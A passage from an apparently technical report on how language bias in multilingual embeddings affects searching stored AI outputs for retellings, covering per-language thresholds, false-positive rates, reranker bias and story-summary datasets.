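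Chinese results improved greatly with the correction, so language bias was probably their main problem. Russian results were poor on Belebele with or without the correction but very good on XQuAD, which suggests that something about the Belebele data caused the low figure, rather than a general weakness in Russian. All these tests used translated passages, and the searches were questions, which share less with a passage than a retelling would.

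#### Rarer languages

Chinese and Hindi are among the most widely used languages in the world, so the amount of text in a language cannot be the whole explanation. A different script also seems to matter. Goworek and colleagues found that search worked best overall in languages with a lot of training data, but embeddings had the largest advantage over BM25 and over translated documents for languages with little data and for pairs with different scripts. A retelling in a language with little training data is therefore generally harder to find, but embeddings help more there.

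The results by language in Peng and colleagues' competition seem to contradict this, but database size probably explains more of the difference than language does. The best system found a match for every Malay post and 99% of Thai posts, but only 92% of English posts. The systems searched fewer than 700 claims in Malay or Thai and about 145,000 in English.

#### One threshold for several languages

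Language bias makes a single threshold stricter for retellings in another language. With λ at 0.2, a threshold of 0.70 requires a similarity in meaning of 0.63 when the retelling and its source share a language, but 0.88 when they don't. The provider would therefore miss many retellings in other languages that it would have caught in the original language. If it lowered the threshold to catch them, it would flag more honest essays written in a language common in the store.

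The obvious remedy is to search the outputs in each language separately and set a threshold for each combination of languages. *The Cross-Lingual Cost* (2025) offers some support for this from searches in Arabic and English. When all the documents were in one language, asking in the other caused essentially no failures. Failures appeared when the search had to rank Arabic and English documents together. The bias also varied by model. BGE-M3 appeared to favour English passages for English questions, while multilingual-E5 tended to favour passages in the question's language.

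Searching each language separately gives honest essays more chances to match. If a provider allowed a 1% false positive rate in each of ten languages and the errors were independent, it would flag 9.6% of honest essays. To keep the total at 1%, it would have to raise every threshold somewhat, allowing only about 0.1% per language.

Another option is to subtract each language's average embedding from the embedding of every text in that language. In the simple model above, this removes the language part completely. According to *SHIFT* (2026), such corrections can also remove some of the meaning from real embeddings.

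Reranking the leading candidates with a second model may not solve the problem. *All Languages Matter* (2026) found that multilingual rerankers are also biased toward English and the language of the query. Documents in these languages made up about 60% of those selected by one reranker, BGE-Reranker.

### Free retelling of longer texts

The largest gap in the evidence is in free retellings of whole stories or articles. The most suitable material is *Tell Me Again* (2024), a collection of story summaries from different language editions of Wikipedia that Hatzel and Biemann used to train story-emb. People wrote these summaries for different readers, so they differ in content as well as language. However, they are usually separate accounts of the same film or book rather than retellings of each other.

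Researchers have mostly used the collection in English. Story-emb did so, and Hatzel and colleagues took the stories for their similarity competition from its English part. No one seems to have published how often a search finds the matching summary when both texts stay in their original languages. Such a test would be fairly easy to run, and comparing its results with those from the translated version would separate the effect of language from the effect of free retelling.

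Until then, the worked model gives a rough idea of how omission and translation combine. In the earlier example, a retelling that kept half of the detail scored 0.97 against its source and 0.80 against other outputs on the subject. If the source is in English, the retelling is in Spanish and λ is again 0.2, the score against the source falls to 0.77. Spanish outputs on the same subject score 0.84, so the search returns one of them instead of the source, although a complete translation would have found its source.

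If the provider searches the English outputs separately, the source ranks first again, scoring 0.77 against 0.64 for its English rivals. In this model, the change of language then doesn't affect the ranking, because it shrinks all the scores in proportion. The retelling still loses detail, which correcting for language cannot restore.
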